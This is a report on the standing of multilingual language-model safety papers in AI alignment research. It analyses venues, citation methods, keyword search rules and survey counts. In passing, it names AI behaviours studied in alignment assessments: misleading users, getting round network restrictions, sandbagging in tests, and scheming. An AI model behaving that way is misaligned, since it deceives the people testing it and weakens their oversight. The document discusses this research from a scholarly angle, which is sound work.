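# The standing of multilingual safety papers in AI alignment research: venues, citations and careers

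## What multilingual safety research is and what its standing consists of

Multilingual safety research studies whether language models behave safely in languages other than English, and how developers could make them do so. A large language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to answer questions, translate, summarise and do other language tasks; assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). They write in many languages, but most safety work happens in English. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that most multilingual safety benchmarks, the standard test sets for comparing models, cover between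 10 and 20 of the more than 7,000 languages that people speak.

AI alignment is a neighbouring field whose researchers try to keep capable AI systems working towards their intended goals and under human oversight. How much recognition these researchers give multilingual safety papers is an open question, and it is relevant to people who choose research subjects, admit fellows or award grants.

### How developers train a model to be safe

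Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a huge body of text and can then continue almost any passage, a harmful one as readily as a harmless one. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers by fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen data) and by applying reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from people's judgements of the model's answers.

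Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to prevent harm. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, call a model safe if it avoids harmful, illegal, toxic, dangerous or biased content and stays useful to its users. A model that refused every request would meet the first condition but not the second. Refusals are the most visible product of safety training, and Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues (2024), in *Translating Safety*, a policy primer from the AI company Cohere, describe them as a core guardrail. Developers then look for gaps by red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that bring out unwanted behaviour. An input designed to get past the safeguards is called a jailbreak.

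All of this requires example requests, good and bad answers, and people able to judge them in a particular language. Peppin and colleagues reported that the datasets for fine-tuning and preference training were almost entirely English. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum still described safety training in other languages as rare and, where it happens, limited to a handful of high-resource languages. It gave no figures, though its members include companies that do such training. A high-resource language, such as English, Mandarin or Spanish, has plenty of digital text and labelled data to train on. Thousands of languages are low-resource, meaning they have little of either.

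### What alignment research covers

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities against human intentions, values or norms. Taken literally, this definition covers a chatbot that helps someone commit a crime in Swahili. The field's central questions are narrower: whether a system pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended, whether it misleads the people who test it, and whether they could still correct it or switch it off.

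Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5, which reports the company's pre-release tests, covers safeguards and alignment in separate chapters. The safeguards chapter gives results on harmful requests, child safety, self-harm and election integrity. The alignment assessment covers behaviour such as misleading users, trying to get round network restrictions, and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test. The chapters overlap somewhat, since the alignment assessment also scores how far the model cooperates with misuse. But multilingual safety papers mostly study refusals, toxic output and jailbreaks, which are closer to the subjects of the safeguards chapter. An alignment researcher may therefore leave such papers unread because they belong to a neighbouring field, without having a low opinion of them.

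Lemofouet and colleagues use "safety alignment" to mean training a model to avoid harmful output, so a paper can have "alignment" in its title and still lie outside the narrower field of alignment research. In this report, core alignment work means research in that narrower field, on keeping capable AI systems to their intended goals and under human oversight. A multilingual safety paper is one whose main subject is the safety of language models in one or more languages other than English.

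### The papers of October 2023

Research on harmful text in languages other than English is older than today's chat assistants. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety papers by language, mentions 2021 studies of disinformation in Bulgarian social media and offensive language in Nepali. Those studies dealt with text written by people. Safety training raised the new question of whether the training works in languages it did not cover.

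Two papers posted online in October 2023 made multilingual safety a research subject: Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, which is dated by its later conference version. Both found that leading models' protections were weaker outside English. In *All Languages Matter*, a benchmark paper from the same month, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) found some evidence that English safety training carries over to other languages, but concluded that developers still need to train for safety in those languages directly.

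Part of the effect came from how Yong, Menghini and Bach framed the finding. They argued that thin coverage of a language had previously hurt mainly its speakers, but now put every user of a model at risk. This made it a security problem as well as a fairness problem, and AI safety researchers already worked on security. By August 2026 there was enough literature for a systematic review. Lemofouet and colleagues kept 50 studies from about 1,500 search results and sorted them into training methods, risks, benchmarks, and the transfer of safety from one language to another.

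### Standing, quality and importance

Standing is the recognition that a body of work receives. It differs from quality, which is whether the methods are sound and the conclusions correct, and from importance, which is how much depends on the answer to the question being studied. A careful paper on a question that affects nobody has quality but no importance. Neither quality nor importance guarantees that researchers in a given field will notice the work.

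Official statements about multilingual safety mostly concern its importance, which alignment researchers can accept without reading any papers on it. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise a need for evaluations in under-represented languages, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities lists multilingual safety as a shared international priority.

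The subject's importance is also open to dispute. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two models in ten languages by government AI safety institutes and partner offices. Safeguards outside English tended to be only slightly weaker, with every language within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. The reported results come from a single run per language, and the models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, are well behind the leading systems of 2026. Still, a researcher who knows these results might reasonably think the subject less urgent than it looked in 2023. If multilingual safety papers turn out to have low standing, alignment researchers may have considered the subject and judged it minor, or they may never have come across the papers.

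A small literature can be widely read, so the amount of multilingual safety research is also not a measure of its standing. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes multilingual safety as "massively underrepresented as a research domain", a description it takes from the 2025 survey by Yong, Ermis and colleagues. This refers to how little research exists.

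### Three measures and their gaps

Three signs of recognition that an outsider can count are the venues that publish multilingual safety papers, the citations the papers receive in core alignment work, and the positions their authors go on to hold.

A venue records a decision by reviewers. In machine learning the most prestigious venues are conferences, where in many other sciences they would be journals, and four kinds of publication differ a good deal in what they prove:

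- A conference paper has passed peer review, in which several researchers assess each submission and the leading conferences turn most of them down. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the main general conferences in machine learning. ACL and EMNLP lead in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. The label "∗ACL venues" covers the conferences and workshops whose papers appear in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics.
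- A workshop is a short meeting on one theme, usually alongside a conference. Its reviewing is lighter and its acceptance rate usually higher, and many workshops let authors submit the same work to a conference afterwards. It brings less prestige.
- A preprint is a manuscript that its authors put online without peer review. Machine-learning researchers read and cite preprints freely, because reviewing takes months. The format itself confers no prestige, so a preprint's reputation depends on its authors and its readers.
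- A forum post appears on a site such as LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers publish arguments and results and readers vote and comment. A university hiring committee will usually give it little weight. Among alignment researchers a well-received post can count for as much as a paper.

The label alone may reveal little about a paper's standing, as the two papers of October 2023 show. Both began as preprints. Deng and colleagues' paper later appeared at the main ICLR 2024 conference. Yong, Menghini and Bach presented theirs at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on socially responsible language modelling, where it won the best paper award from 121 submissions (Brown CS, *Yong Zheng-Xin, Cristina Menghini, And Stephen Bach Earn A Socially Responsible Language*, 2024). A tally of conference papers would omit the workshop paper despite its award.

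Venue records have two further gaps. They include only accepted papers, and Yong, Ermis and colleagues concede that their survey may have missed rejected papers and work not yet reviewed. They also reflect only the judgment of reviewers in the venue's own field. Acceptance at ACL shows that specialists in language processing thought well of a paper, which is some evidence of its quality but rather weak evidence of what alignment researchers think of it.

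Citations come nearer to that, provided the citing paper is itself core alignment work, but a citation count doesn't distinguish use from mere mention. A paper may cite another to build on its method, to try to refute it, or to support a passing remark. Peppin and colleagues, for example, cite both October 2023 papers together in their introduction to support one general statement about safeguards. A paper can also have influence without being cited, as when a laboratory adds languages to its internal tests after someone there reads a preprint.

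The third measure is authors' careers. Many people enter alignment research through an entry programme, meaning a fellowship, mentorship or residency that trains newcomers, and some go on to jobs in AI laboratories. Authors' success in getting these places and jobs can be judged only against the number who applied. If a programme with 50 places admits one author of multilingual safety papers, that is a good result if two such authors applied and a poor one if forty did, but the public list of fellows doesn't show how many applied. Selectors also see references, interviews and test tasks, so the paper may have helped, hurt or made no difference.

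The 2025 survey provides direct evidence about venues, but there seems to be no comparable study of citations from core alignment work or of authors' careers.

### Who needs the answer

A student who hopes to work in alignment has to decide whether a first paper on multilingual safety will help. Careers are the most relevant evidence, followed by citations from core alignment work, which show whether likely employers read such papers. Venues show only where she could expect to publish. If the evidence is discouraging, she could still do multilingual work by taking a question that alignment researchers already ask, such as whether a model misleads its testers, and studying it in Hindi or Yoruba.

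Entry programmes must decide how much weight to give a multilingual safety paper in an application. Selectors who treat the subject's low standing as a sign of low quality will turn away good applicants and so lower its standing further. They can read the paper instead. Evidence about venues is of limited use to them. If work on languages other than English is harder to get into conferences, selectors should count a workshop paper less against the applicant.

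Of the three, a funder deciding whether to pay for more of this research has the hardest time interpreting its standing. Low standing may mean neglect, in which case a modest grant could achieve a lot, or it may mean that informed people looked at the subject and chose to work on something else. Counts of venues, citations and jobs would look alike in both cases, so the funder has to judge importance separately, and there is plenty of material for doing so. *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) describes for policymakers and researchers the obstacles to closing the gap between a few dominant languages and the rest. The Frontier Model Forum asks for investment in people who combine fluency in other languages with expertise in cyber security or in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Measures of standing can help the funder predict whether the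 people trained with the money would find readers and employers in alignment research or have to look elsewhere.

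## Deciding which papers count as multilingual safety and which as core alignment

To count venues, citations or careers, a researcher first needs a list of multilingual safety papers and, to see whether core alignment authors take notice of them, a list of core alignment papers. No index has either list. The rule for compiling them matters a great deal, because whether a multilingual paper counts as core alignment can depend on the rule.

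### Finding the multilingual safety papers

Some papers are borderline under the definition of a multilingual safety paper. A paper on detecting hate speech in Bengali tweets concerns text that people wrote, so it falls outside the definition unless the detector also screens a model's output. A paper that introduces a new jailbreak in English and adds a page of results in French covers multilingual safety, but not as its main subject. Someone has to read at least the abstract to settle such cases.

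Searching titles for "multilingual" misses some of these papers, such as *AfriGuard* (2026), on safety and refusal in African languages, and a paper on South-East Asian languages that Lemofouet and colleagues cite. A good search therefore also includes the names of languages and regions, although each name brings in unrelated papers too.

"Alignment" is a poor search term for finding these papers. In language processing, cross-lingual alignment often means training a model to represent a sentence and its translation similarly, which has nothing to do with human oversight. Silva (2026) mentions another unrelated sense, image registration (matching up two pictures of the same scene), in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how conference papers treat safety and race. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) grouped 281 alignment papers from language-processing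 venues by topic and found 21 on multilingual training and cross-lingual alignment. Some of this work examines how safety or moral judgements carry over between languages, but papers that treat additional languages mainly as a technical problem wouldn't count as multilingual safety.

### Three rules for core alignment

The most careful way to mark out core alignment is to pick a few papers that clearly belong to the field, collect the papers that cite them, and read those to decide which to keep. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) began with four papers, found 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept 94. It dropped papers that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, which a keyword search can't do. But a list made by hand reflects its compilers' taste, and this one also reflects reputation, because its compilers sorted the 576 papers by citation count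 and limited the final number partly for lack of time. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so the list favours them and is a bad place to look for references to multilingual safety papers, most of which date from late 2023 or after.

Keyword searches take less work, and other people can repeat them. But words have several meanings, and a survey can leave out a topic merely because its terms are hard to search for. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) had to restrict its literature search to computer science because the phrase "value alignment" kept matching papers in engineering and mathematics. For *AI safety*, an early statistical survey of the field, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) adjusted their queries until about 90 per cent of a sample of the results were relevant. They never got clean enough results for some topics, such as verifiability, so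 the survey has no figures for them.

The third rule classifies papers by their authors' institutions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. There is a good case for starting with such companies, because their safety and reliability papers have far more citations than those of leading universities, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). But the rule treats a few employers' priorities as those of the whole field. None of the 80 papers was specifically about multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact, although researchers elsewhere work on it.

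In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) combined two of these approaches. No peer-reviewed conference is devoted exclusively to AI safety, so they took an existing collection of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work by 35 laboratories and individual researchers, for a total of 1,780 papers.

Whether a paper on refusals such as *AfriGuard* counts as core alignment depends on which of these rules is used. The compiler of a reading list on intended goals and human oversight would probably leave it out, because its subject is whether a model turns down harmful requests. A keyword rule that covers "jailbreaking" or "guardrails" could well include it. An institution rule would include it if Anthropic employees had written it, but not if it came from a university. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* was written by three researchers at Brown University,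 so it could not have been among the 80 company papers.

Whether a paper on reasoning in mixed languages counts as safety research depends on what it studies. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a model may switch between English and Chinese while doing so. If the paper is about whether a human overseer can still follow those steps, someone compiling a reading list has good reason to include it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the monitoring of written-out reasoning was a subject in AI safety papers but not in AI ethics papers. A keyword rule would catch the paper if the abstract mentioned "unfaithful reasoning" but miss it if the abstract mentioned only "code-switching", the linguists' term for changing language in mid-speech. If the researchers measured only the accuracy of the answers, the paper isn't about safety and belongs on neither list.

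A strict definition of core alignment leaves very few peer-reviewed papers. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 main-conference papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and counted 2,182 as safety research. Interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings), red-teaming and alignment training made up 72 per cent of these. Only 14 papers dealt mainly with scheming and deception, 2 with control (keeping a possibly untrustworthy model in check) and 113 with scalable oversight (supervising systems whose work people can't easily verify). A multilingual jailbreak paper would count as safety research under Silva's rules, which include attacks on language models, but not as core alignment if that term covered only scheming, control and oversight. That definition would leave only 129 papers.

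### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well a search works. Precision is the share of the papers found that belong on the list. Recall is the share of the papers belonging on the list that the search found.

Suppose a conference publishes 1,000 papers, 40 of which are multilingual safety papers. A search for "multilingual" and "safety" returns 50 papers, including 30 of the 40, so precision is 30/50, or 60 per cent, and recall is 30/40, or 75 per cent. With the names of fifty languages added, the search returns 95 papers, including 38 of the 40. Precision falls to 38/95, or 40 per cent, while recall rises to 38/40, or 95 per cent.

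The second search is better, provided that someone reads the 95 abstracts and removes the 57 irrelevant ones. Reading can't fix the first search, because the ten missing papers never appeared in its results. Those ten are also unlikely to be a random sample. Most will be papers on a single language whose authors had no reason to write "multilingual", so the first search would undercount papers on the languages that get the least attention.

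Real searches can have similarly low precision. Dönmez and Falenska began with 37,260 abstracts and kept the 1,089 that contained at least two of seven keywords: alignment, value, moral, feedback, reinforcement, preferences and sociotechnical. They then removed groups of papers on clearly different topics, such as medicine and code generation, which left 790. Three annotators read the titles and abstracts of all 790 and judged 497 to be about alignment. If none of the papers removed by topic were about alignment, the keyword search had a precision of 497/1,089, or 46 per cent. Its recall is unknown, since nobody read the roughly 36,000 abstracts that failed the keyword test, which could easily include a paper on refusals in Hausa.

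### How Roytburg and Miller drew two lists

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how much AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They had to draw two lists from one body of papers and look for links between them, which is the same task as here, though they weren't studying languages. They described their method in enough detail for others to copy or criticise it.

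The study covers 102,329 papers from twelve venues for the years 2020 to 2025. Four of the venues are general AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), five are language-processing venues, including ACL and EMNLP, and three specialise in ethics, fairness or trustworthy machine learning. The 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML were not yet available.

Roytburg and Miller filtered this collection in two steps. They first kept any paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which they had taken by hand from surveys of the two fields. This left 11,831 papers. They then gave the titles and abstracts to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which decided whether each paper's main contribution was to safety or ethics. The final set had 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

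Each paper then received a score:

score = safety keyword matches ÷ (safety keyword matches + ethics keyword matches)

A paper that scores 1 counts as "pure" safety, one that scores 0 as "pure" ethics, and anything in between as mixed. There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. The score depends only on vocabulary, even though the language model also assigned each paper to a category.

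The effect on a multilingual paper is easy to see with an invented example. A team tests a chat assistant in Hausa and Yoruba, attacks it with harmful requests, adds a protective filter and measures how much abusive text still gets through. The team could describe this one study in four ways, with each matching term counted once:

| Terms in the abstract | Safety matches | Ethics matches | Score | Label |
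|---|---|---|---|---|
| jailbreaking, guardrails, hate speech | 2 | 1 | 2/3 = 0.67 | mixed |
| jailbreaking, guardrails, toxic text | 2 | 0 | 2/2 = 1 | pure safety |
| refusal, hate speech | 0 | 1 | 0/1 = 0 | pure ethics |
| refusal, toxic text | 0 | 0 | none | dropped at the first filter |

The table uses the keyword lists in the study's appendix. These contain only about 80 terms each, so the full lists may treat some of these words differently. The printed safety list also includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in papers of every kind. Adding "testing" to the third abstract would change its label from pure ethics to mixed.

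Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 225 papers that they had labelled by hand. The safety terms matched 91 per cent of the safety papers, and the ethics terms matched 80 per cent of the ethics papers. These recall figures are probably too high, because the test papers came from the same surveys as the keywords. False matches were also common, at 41 per cent for the safety terms and 56 per cent for the ethics terms, so they added the language model.

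For the second filter, two annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions. They agreed with each other on 111, and one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between annotators as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but 111/120 is 0.925, so the figure appears to be plain agreement. The check is still reassuring about precision, but it doesn't measure recall, because all 120 papers had already passed the keyword filter.

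Papers from the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the \*ACL venues, passed the second filter at the lowest rate. The model kept 2,156 of 6,174 keyword matches, or 35 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for ICLR. Much of the difference may come from ordinary language-processing papers that happened to contain a keyword. But the model also had instructions to reject dataset or survey papers without a novel contribution in ethics or safety. Many multilingual safety papers are benchmarks, so a strict reading of this instruction could have removed some of them.

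### What the co-authorship results show

Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the set and linked those who had written together. Homophily, the share of links that join two people from the same group, was 83.1 per cent overall, 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would give about 50 per cent.

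The overall figure is higher than both of its parts because a link between the groups lowers both the safety figure and the ethics figure but counts only once in the total. For every 100 links between the groups, the two lower figures imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, are within a group.

This calculation works only with two groups, yet 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors are mixed. Roytburg and Miller must have either omitted the mixed authors or assigned each to the nearer side, but they don't explain which. Omitting them is hard to reconcile with the definitions. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never share a paper, because every keyword would have to be both a safety term and an ethics term, so homophily would be 100 per cent. Roytburg and Miller's statement that over four in five collaborations join people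 "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics" is therefore doubtful.

Some of the homophily also comes from the labelling. Authors get their labels from their papers, and co-authors share papers, so they tend to get the same label. Roytburg and Miller found significantly higher homophily in their data than in networks where they had shuffled the labels at random. But shuffling breaks the connection between labels and papers, so this comparison can't show how much of the homophily comes from the labelling.

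The separation looks milder when measured by distance in co-authorship links, or hops. A co-author's co-author is two hops away. Within five hops, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent under shuffled labels. But ethics researchers were slightly more likely to be connected to safety researchers than to each other, since only 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs were connected within five hops, compared with 23.6 per cent of safety–safety pairs. At seven hops, cross-group pairs no longer differed statistically significantly from the average for pairs within a group.

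Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was 52.9 per cent, so most of this concentration would exist however the authors were labelled. Research networks usually have a few very prolific members who lie on many of the paths.

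Roytburg and Miller's list of safety papers is much broader than core alignment. They included robustness, verification and all work on explaining models, while Silva restricted safety to highly capable systems and risks such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Silva found 1,882 of their safety papers in her own collection and classified only 27.3 per cent of them as safety, with 32.1 per cent under general machine learning, 31.0 per cent under reliability and explanation, and 9.6 per cent under ethics. The two studies agreed far better on ethics, where 81.1 per cent of the papers kept their label.

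Roytburg and Miller also didn't record which languages a paper studies, and their printed keyword lists contain no language terms. Their results therefore can't show whether researchers who write multilingual safety papers fall among the safety researchers, among the ethics researchers or between the two groups. Adding language information to the 6,442 papers would help, but it wouldn't recover any multilingual papers that the filters had removed. A new study would do better to search for multilingual papers separately. It could also label authors by what they wrote before a collaboration began, so that the shared paper didn't determine their labels.

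### What the indexes cover

The choice of index limits which papers can appear on either list, whatever rule is used to sort them. The ACL Anthology provides abstracts and is the natural place to look for multilingual work, but it doesn't cover NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, covers those conferences but has no abstracts. Roytburg and Miller took the missing abstracts from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two general indexes of research papers, and from OpenReview, a site that many machine-learning conferences use for submissions. This gave them abstracts for 97.7 per cent of the 49,725 papers from outside the ACL Anthology. About 800 NeurIPS papers still lacked one, so a keyword search can find those only by title.

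Researchers also decide which parts of a conference to include. Silva included only main-conference papers, leaving out workshops, dataset tracks and Findings, a series for papers accepted outside the main programme. That rule includes the ICLR paper by Deng and colleagues but excludes the prize-winning workshop paper by Yong, Menghini and Bach. It could also exclude safety benchmarks published in dataset tracks.

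Preprints cause double counting when an index holds separate records for a preprint and its conference version. For example, Roytburg and Miller's 2025 preprint and the conference version of July 2026, Roytburg and Miller (2026), have the same title but partly different abstracts. If nobody merges the records, the work counts twice in a list of papers, and its citations may be divided between two entries. Comparing titles finds most duplicates but misses papers whose titles have changed, so someone should also check the authors' names. The merged entry should keep both dates, because a paper can collect citations as a preprint for months before it has a venue.

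Cleaning up the records takes time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review that drew on four digital libraries and the citation trails of nine papers, had to remove 264 of 2,042 records because they were duplicates, editorials or keynotes, or named no author. Roytburg and Miller avoided this work by excluding preprints altogether. That is reasonable for a study of conferences, but it would badly distort a list of core alignment work, much of which first appears as preprints and may never go to a conference.

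Forum posts are missing simply because they don't belong to any proceedings. Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments. Roytburg and Miller cite an Alignment Forum post in their account of AI safety, yet their collection could not have included it. To address this problem, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took preprints from the websites of their 35 laboratories and researchers, which helps with unpublished papers but not with forum discussions. Anyone who wants posts on the core alignment list has to collect them directly from the forums. The posts' references also need separate treatment because they are usually links in the text, which citation indexes don't reliably record.

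## Where multilingual safety papers are published

The best evidence on venues is the 2025 survey of safety papers by language that Yong and colleagues presented at EMNLP. It covers ∗ACL conferences and workshops from 2020 to 2024. They left out ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML because they believed language-processing venues had the most linguistic variety. If they were right, languages other than English get even less attention in safety papers at general machine-learning conferences.

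### How the survey counted papers

Yong and colleagues searched abstracts for the words "safe" and "safety" and annotated the nearly 300 papers that matched. They discarded 28 per cent as unrelated to language model safety, and their yearly counts total 218 papers. They sorted these by topic and by language: English only, one other language, or two or more languages. Where a paper named no language, they looked up its training and test data.

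To check the labels, pairs of annotators independently labelled the same 20 papers, in four rounds with a new set of papers each time. On whether a paper covers a language other than English, the average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.81. If about a quarter of the papers do, that is one or two disagreements per 20 papers. Average agreement on topics was slightly higher, at 0.83, but varied more between pairs. Yong and colleagues consider the topic labels the least certain.

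The survey's language groups don't quite match the definition of a multilingual safety paper. A paper that tests a new jailbreak in English and Chinese counts as multilingual even if language is a side issue, which makes the total too high. The total also leaves out a paper on abusive output in Hindi if its abstract contains "toxic" but neither "safe" nor "safety". It isn't clear which error is larger.

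### Growing numbers and steady shares

The last two columns of this table are calculations from the survey's yearly counts.

| Year | English only | All others | Gap | Share of others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 9 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 18 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 83 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues describe a growing language gap and write that the increase in papers was disproportionately in English-only research. The gap did grow in absolute terms, from 5 papers to 83, but the share of papers on other languages didn't fall. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of English-only papers grew by a factor of 4.5 and the number of all others by a factor of 4.4.

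The share has not clearly risen either. It was 19 per cent (6 of 31 papers) for 2020 to 2022 and 23 per cent (43 of 187) for 2023 and 2024. The early yearly shares are based on so few papers that one more on another language in 2020 would have raised that year's share from 14 to 25 per cent.

The number of multilingual safety papers is low, which matters most to someone who wants to know how much safety research exists on Tamil. Their share of all safety papers is more useful for judging their standing. Safety research at these venues grew more than fourfold in a single year, and work on languages other than English grew at about the same rate, which suggests that neither authors nor reviewers had been losing interest in it.

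In the survey by Yong and colleagues, English-only papers outnumber the others in every topic. The gaps are widest in jailbreaking and in "LLM alignment", a category that includes training algorithms such as RLHF. These gaps are differences in the number of papers, so a topic with many papers can have a wide gap even if its share of multilingual work is normal. Multilingual work could still be scarcest in the topics closest to alignment researchers' interests, but the counts don't establish this. The shortage is clearer in privacy and policy, which had almost no multilingual papers.

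English appears in nearly ten times as many papers as Chinese, which comes second. Most languages appear only in papers that cover many languages at once. Afrikaans, for example, appears in a single paper, along with about 30 other languages. A paper that broad can report a score for Afrikaans but has little room to examine what counts as harmful in Afrikaans or why a model fails in that language.

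### Conferences and workshops

Yong and colleagues also compared conferences with workshops, whose reviewing is lighter. Workshops published 25.0 per cent of the safety papers on a single language other than English, 19.2 per cent of the multilingual papers and 17.0 per cent of the English-only papers. They suggest that research on languages other than English may face a higher barrier at prestigious conferences, or that workshops may be better at fostering new areas.

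The survey gives only percentages here, but few combinations of whole numbers fit them. The closest is 6 of 24 papers on a single non-English language, 5 of 26 multilingual papers and 29 of 171 English-only papers. These reconstructed counts total 221, three more than the yearly counts add up to, so the true numbers may differ slightly.

If the reconstruction is roughly right, the whole finding depends on two papers. At the English-only rate, about 4 of the 24 papers would have appeared in workshops, compared with the actual 6. The uncertainty is correspondingly large:

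difference = 6/24 − 29/171 = 0.250 − 0.170 = 0.080

standard error = √(0.250 × 0.750 / 24 + 0.170 × 0.830 / 171) = 0.093

95% interval = 0.080 ± 1.96 × 0.093 = −0.10 to +0.26

The true difference could be anywhere from 10 percentage points in favour of conferences to 26 points in favour of workshops, so the data do not establish a barrier but are consistent with a large one. A survey would need about 400 papers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8 points.

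Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that conferences are less likely to accept such work, because authors choose where to submit. Someone who studies gender stereotypes in Italian may prefer the Workshop on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing because the people she wants to reach will be there. Showing a barrier would require acceptance rates, and therefore data on rejected papers. Submissions on OpenReview already have a field for the languages studied, but it isn't public. Yong and colleagues ask the ∗ACL organisers to publish it. If the published data included rejected papers, anyone could compare acceptance rates by language.

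### Two reviews that go beyond the ∗ACL venues

Two later reviews searched for papers regardless of venue. For *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) searched Google Scholar in May 2025 and added papers from an earlier survey of safety datasets and from an AI search tool. They kept 43 papers from June 2021 to June 2025 and published a count by venue. They write that they excluded papers on only one language, although ten of the datasets they describe cover just one. Their sample probably underrepresents single-language papers.

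Lemofouet and colleagues focused on low-resource languages, especially African ones. They found about 1,500 records in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and a preprint server, and 1,300 remained after they removed duplicates. A program that checked dates and keywords reduced these to 242. They then gave the language model Claude Sonnet their criteria and each paper's title and abstract, and it selected 70. Checks by hand left 50. They excluded work that was only about English or had no empirical results.

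Lemofouet and colleagues don't list the 50 papers separately or count their venues. But their references include 48 different works on multilingual safety or on training models for low-resource languages, which must overlap heavily with the 50. The right-hand column below is a count of those 48, made in October 2026 from the venues in the reference list.

| Type of publication | Krasnodębska and colleagues | Lemofouet and colleagues (references) |
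|---|---|---|
| ∗ACL conferences, including Findings | 15 | 15 |
| Other conferences | 7 | 4 |
| Workshops | 7 | 6 |
| Journals | 1 | 0 |
| Preprints or no venue given | 13 | 23 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

The two columns share at least six papers, so they aren't independent. Both show that multilingual safety papers regularly get into conferences, most of which specialise in language processing. Six of the 15 ∗ACL papers in Lemofouet and colleagues' reference list were in the main programmes of ACL, EMNLP or EACL, the European conference. Five were in Findings, and four were in industry, demonstration or smaller specialist proceedings.

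General machine-learning conferences account for far fewer papers. Krasnodębska and colleagues found three at ICLR and one at AAAI, and the other list has two at ICLR. Each list also has one paper from the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a newer meeting. Neither has a paper from the main programme of NeurIPS or ICML. The lists are small samples, and there is no matching count of English-only safety papers to compare them with, so they don't show that these conferences are closed to the subject.

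The number of preprints is also less reliable than it looks. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite PolyGuard, a tool for filtering harmful text in 17 languages, as a preprint and PolygloToxicityPrompts, a test set of 425,000 prompts, as a COLM paper. Lemofouet and colleagues do the reverse. Reference lists go out of date when a conference accepts a preprint, and writers often copy the preprint's details even after that. Nine of the 23 preprints in the longer list also went online only in 2026, so there was little time for a venue to accept them before the review came out in August. To count the papers that never passed peer review, a researcher has to look up each title again.

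### Where the best-known papers appeared

The early papers were published within a year. Deng and colleagues' study of multilingual jailbreaks appeared at ICLR 2024, and *All Languages Matter* appeared in the Findings of ACL 2024. The same volume includes *The Language Barrier* by Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), which examined why safety training works less well in some languages. They found that additional training in high-resource languages made models safer, while training in low-resource languages brought little improvement, and they traced the problem to pre-training. Their abstract presents multilingual safety as a concern for alignment research, but they published the paper in a language-processing venue.

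More recent work has reached main programmes. EMNLP 2024 accepted *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, on training models to avoid both globally recognised and locally specific harms. The survey by Yong and colleagues was in the main proceedings of EMNLP 2025, and the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues was a long paper at EACL 2026. Six of the 48 works in the reference list above come from EMNLP 2025, counting Findings and demonstrations.

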